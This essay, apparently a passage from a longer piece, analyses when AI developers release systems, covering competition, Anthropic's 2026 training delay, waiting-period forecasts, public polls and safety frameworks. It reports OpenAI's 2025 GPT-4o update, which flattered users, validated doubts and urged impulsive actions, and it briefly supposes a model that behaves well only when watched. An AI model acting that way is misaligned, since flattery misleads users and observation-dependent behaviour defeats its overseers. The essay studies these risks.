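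Users also affect the cost of waiting. If half of the potential customers refused to use the system until someone had shown it to be safe, a month's delay would cost the developer only $50 million. The developer would then wait 16 months rather than nine and release the system with a 10% chance of failure. If people acted on the safety demands they express in surveys, they would slow developers down in this way.

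Competition pushes companies to release early. A rival that releases first can take customers for good, which makes waiting more expensive. Caution can also seem pointless if a rival will soon release an equally dangerous system. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,386 employees of leading AI companies wrote that each company is under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing automated AI research.

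The example leaves out a lot, including that a real developer doesn't know its system's chance of failure and may learn more about it after release than before.

### Why did OpenAI release a flattering chatbot?

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and made it noticeably more sycophantic, telling people what they wanted to hear. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a model that validated doubts, fueled anger and urged impulsive actions. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

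Users' approval influenced the update during training and in a later trial. During training, OpenAI scores a model's responses and adjusts the model to produce more responses like the high-scoring ones. For this update, it added a score based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that this and other changes weakened the influence of the main score, which had been limiting flattery. Before the full release, the company gave the new version to a small number of users, who seemed to like it.

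Some of OpenAI's expert testers thought the model's behavior felt slightly off. But test results were good and users were happy, and because the company had no release test for sycophancy, the testers' impressions were its only evidence against release. It released the model and later called this "the wrong call".

The users in the trial hadn't knowingly accepted a risk. A user who is told her plan to quit her job is brilliant may press thumbs-up right away, and if the plan fails a year later, her rating stays the same. A developer that trains on such ratings learns what pleases people at the time.

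This is a problem for alignment because many of the worst faults are hard for users to see. People notice when a chatbot is slow or refuses a reasonable request. They are much less likely to notice a security hole in the code it wrote, and they would have no way to notice a model that behaves well only when it seems to be under observation.

Suppose one version of a chatbot refuses 2% of reasonable requests and gives seriously harmful advice once in 100,000 answers. A second version never refuses, but gives such advice ten times as often. Someone who asks 1,000 questions a year would get about 20 refusals from the first version. With the second, she would have about a 10% chance of getting any harmful advice that year, and might not recognize it. About nine in ten such users would see the more dangerous version only as an improvement, and it would look even better in a trial of a few days.

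OpenAI's quick response to the episode is more reassuring. It finished releasing the update on a Friday, saw from early use and feedback by Sunday that something was wrong, and began a full rollback on Monday. It also promised to block future releases over problems such as deception or unreliability, even when user trials look good. Faults that users can see may be fixed quickly, though possibly after reaching millions of people.

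When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Many users protested online, some saying they had lost a companion, and within days OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying customers. The company had withdrawn the April update long before, so the protesters weren't asking for that version, and they may have been a small minority of users. But their success suggests that a developer who finds a fault in a popular model could lose customers by withdrawing it, which would make a faulty system cheaper to release and more expensive to correct.

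### Can a developer afford to wait?

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), published on November 30, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, described several ways the company had recently held back. It delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. StanislavKrym (2026), in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, quotes the explanation that Anthropic wanted time to improve the model's alignment and protect it from theft. Amodei said no safety or security incident had prompted the delay.

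In a separate decision, Anthropic paused the general release of new frontier models, the most capable kind, until it could improve its software for detecting misuse. It also limited its own employees' use of one model while it strengthened its monitoring, according to a passage quoted by Johnson (2026) in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that the company has moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work and is moving more than 100 others.

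These decisions are evidence against the claim that competition always forces developers to release as early as possible. Amodei says Anthropic has given up revenue or part of its lead many times. He also argues that caution can spread through a "race to the top". When job candidates choose Anthropic because of a safety practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies then become much more interested in the practice. If caution attracts employees or customers, those gains offset some of the sales lost by waiting a month.

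Investors didn't seem alarmed. Nolan reports that Anthropic's shares rose about 7% when the market opened after the announcement. But the shares had been trading for less than two weeks, and one morning's price isn't enough to tell whether investors welcomed the delay, thought it was too short to matter, or were reacting to something else.

Anthropic is delaying one pretraining run while the rest of its research continues. The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, thinks the delay will make little difference to when dangerous capabilities arrive. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) gives a median estimate of two to three days, which the group considers slightly too low.

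The group expects more from another measure. Anthropic will experiment with waiting 14 days before it uses each new frontier model for research on making future models more capable, and Amodei wants the law to require a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the AI Futures Project's forecasting model to estimate the effect on superintelligence, or AI far beyond human ability. The estimates assume that developers keep applying the waits as progress speeds up:

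| Milestone | Delay from a 14-day wait | Delay from a longer wait |
|---|---|---|
| AI fully automates AI research (Lifland) | about 2 weeks | about 2 months (60 to 90 days) |
| AI can do nearly all white-collar work (Lifland) | about 4 weeks | 3.5 to 5 months (60 to 90 days) |
| Superintelligence (Gould and Bostock) | 37 days | 126 days (60 days) |

All of these figures come from the same forecasting model, so their broad agreement is not independent confirmation. The delays are short because researchers can keep working with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Amodei has written that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, but Gould and Bostock conclude that the current proposals wouldn't add that much time.

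A short delay could still make Anthropic's own model safer. In the illustrative example, six weeks of safety work would cut the chance of failure by about 13%, from 20% to a little over 17%. The reduction would be larger if the extra staff sped up the work. But outsiders can't easily tell what the company has given up by delaying. One reader of StanislavKrym's post asks whether Anthropic had finished one round of pretraining and would have spent the following weeks on later stages of training anyway.

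A worried developer might refuse to stop alone. Suppose it thinks things have an 80% chance of going well if it develops advanced AI quickly, but only a 60% chance if a rival does. By its own estimate, stopping would raise the chance of disaster from 20% to 40% if the rival carried on. This argument holds even for a developer that cares about everyone's losses as much as its own, but it depends on the developer being right that it is the safer one. Most drivers think they are safer than average, and AI companies may be prone to the same error. If three companies each believe they are the safest, none will stop, even though at least two are wrong.

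Karpf's *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) argues that companies racing for market share and investors' money should not police themselves, and that regulation can change what the market rewards. Amodei has also called for legislation, though he considers a complete pause "infeasible and undesirable". He described six weeks as a very substantial delay in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A company with a lead that small would probably lose it after a few such delays unless its rivals slowed down too.

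### What does waiting cost everyone else?

Delay can also hurt people who would have benefited from the system. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), which argues for slower development, Amodei recalls that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. He thinks AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. If he is right, even a short delay would lead to many deaths.

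The illustrative example left out these benefits. If other people lose *B* for every month of delay, the release point with the lowest total cost to society is

(*R* + *B*) ÷ (*L* × *k*)

When *B* is $900 million a month, the best time for society to release the system is when the chance of failure is 20%. A developer that bears 10% of the harm would release at the same time, because it also receives 10% of the benefits ($100 million of the $1 billion a month). A developer releases too early only if its share of the harm is smaller than its share of the benefits. This result assumes that a gain to one person can offset an equal loss to another.

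Public use can also make automated systems safer, as Kalra and Groves assumed for self-driving cars. OpenAI says real-world use helps it spot subtle problems that its tests miss. If so, safety work before release might eventually stop reducing the risk, and a long delay would achieve little.

This argument is strongest for frequent, reversible faults such as flattery and weakest for catastrophic ones. Keeping a release small may not prevent a catastrophe, since most of Anthropic's reported agent incidents in 2026 happened in tests or inside the company.

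### Why does use say so little about catastrophic risk?

People who use a chatbot for recipes bear most of the risk of a bad recipe, so their continued use is at least some evidence that they accept it. But everyone bears the risk of a global catastrophe, including the half of American adults who don't use chatbots.

Even users can do almost nothing to reduce the risk from AI development by leaving. Suppose 50 million people subscribe to an AI service, and its development has a 1% chance of killing everyone. A subscriber who values small changes in her risk of death at $10 million per statistical life would, at that rate, pay $100,000 to remove the danger. If her subscription contributes one fifty-millionth of it, the reduction in her risk from canceling would be worth a fifth of a cent to her, so it would make sense to keep a subscription she found even slightly useful. All 50 million people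 could therefore keep subscribing even if each would pay $100,000 to remove the danger.

Lost customers and lawsuits are also poor deterrents against catastrophes, because a company can't lose more than it is worth. Suppose a failure would cost society $50 trillion and the developer is worth $500 billion. With the same monthly figures as before, the developer would release once the chance of failure fell to 0.2%, but one that bore the whole loss would wait until it fell to 0.002%. A catastrophe might also leave no customers or courts to penalize the developer. Governments would therefore have to set limits before release.

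### Do people want AI development to slow down?

Since use says so little about catastrophic risk, polls are better evidence of what the public wants, although the people who answer them give nothing up. Two large American polls in 2026 asked about the pace of AI. The first was the Pew survey by Gottfried and colleagues. The second came from the Associated Press and the research organization NORC, and Ortutay and Sanders (2026), in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, report the results:

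| Pace of AI | Pew, February 2026 | AP-NORC, published October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Too fast | 63% | 64% |
| About right | 19% | 27% |
| Too slow | 2% | 8% |
| Not sure | 16% | — |

The share of people who said AI was moving too fast was almost the same in both polls, even though OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed many incidents with AI agents in between. The polls used different questions and samples, so this is only weak evidence that the incidents did not change opinion.

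People also want more regulation. In March 2026, 74% of Americans told Quinnipiac University that the government was not doing enough to regulate AI, up from 69% in April 2025. Another 13% said it was doing enough. In the AP-NORC poll, about eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. About half said the same about promoting innovation, and slightly fewer about competing with China.

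CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* reports a September 2026 poll in which Americans wanted to slow AI development but not end it, although most worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people.

Support for caution is also high for superhuman AI. In autumn 2025 the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, polled 2,000 American adults. About 64% said nobody should develop superhuman AI until it is provably safe and controllable, or that nobody should ever develop it. Only 5% favored fast development without regulation.

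Such answers are hard to turn into a release rule because the question didn't define proof. Even proof of better performance might not satisfy people. Quinnipiac asked people to imagine an AI tool proven more accurate than a human at reading medical scans. Only 3% would rely on the AI alone, while 81% wanted both the AI and a human.

Polls can affect developers mainly through politics. In the Pew survey, 67% of Americans had little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively, and about six in ten were not confident that companies would develop and use it responsibly. But politicians have started to respond. Johnson describes the November 2026 midterm elections as partly a voter backlash against AI and the technology industry, and *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports growing calls in Washington for new restrictions.

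### What chance of catastrophe would people accept?

Survey researchers have asked people to name an acceptable death rate for self-driving cars. For catastrophic AI risk, they usually ask people how likely a catastrophe is rather than what level of risk they would accept. Someone who thinks the chance is 5% may find that intolerable, or may think the benefits are worth it.

The estimates also vary widely. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a survey of people attending an event at Harvard University, whose median estimate before the event was about a 50% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly severe loss of power. AI researchers who answered a similar question in 2023 gave a median of 5% and an average of 16.2%. The Harvard audience had chosen to attend an event about this risk, so its answers are weak evidence of what the general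 public thinks.

A better design would combine questions about likelihood and policy. *Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks* (2024) asked people how likely AI was to cause human extinction in the next decade or two, using a slider that started at 0%. It also asked whether society should speed up AI progress, maintain the current rate, slow down or pause indefinitely. Someone who answers 5% and wants to maintain the current rate appears to accept a 5% chance of extinction, while someone who answers 1% and wants to slow down appears to find even that chance unacceptable.

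Researchers could sort respondents this way to get a rough idea of how much risk people will accept in return for AI's benefits. But people may want to slow down because they worry about jobs rather than extinction, and a slider that starts at zero may lower estimates.

### Do AI companies say how much risk they will accept?

Twelve AI companies have published safety frameworks for managing catastrophic risks. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored these frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest overall, at 34%, and the median was 18%.

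One requirement was that a company define its risk tolerance, the maximum risk it will accept, by the likelihood and severity of harm. Every company scored below 25% on this. Many of their limits rely on words like "severe" or "acceptable" without a measurable condition. The low scores partly reflect how new the field is. They also apply to written commitments, so a company could be more careful in practice than its framework requires.

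Several companies measure their risk relative to that of competitors. Stelling and colleagues warn that this could weaken standards across the industry. If one company releases a system with a 2% chance of serious failure, a second can release one at 3% and say that it adds only one percentage point. A third can then use the second company's 3% as its baseline.

The frameworks contain little evidence that companies ask the public how much risk it would accept. Companies have consulted people on other matters, as when Anthropic invited about 1,000 Americans in 2023 to help write principles for how a chatbot should behave. A similar exercise on catastrophic risk would need a specific proposal for people to judge, such as a maximum chance of a disaster that kills a million people, and the frameworks rarely contain one.

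Vague limits also make a company's commitments difficult to enforce. California can fine a large developer up to $1 million each time the developer violates its own framework, but what counts as a violation is legally unclear. In the illustrative example, where each month of waiting costs the developer $100 million, the maximum fine for one violation would equal the cost of about seven hours of delay.
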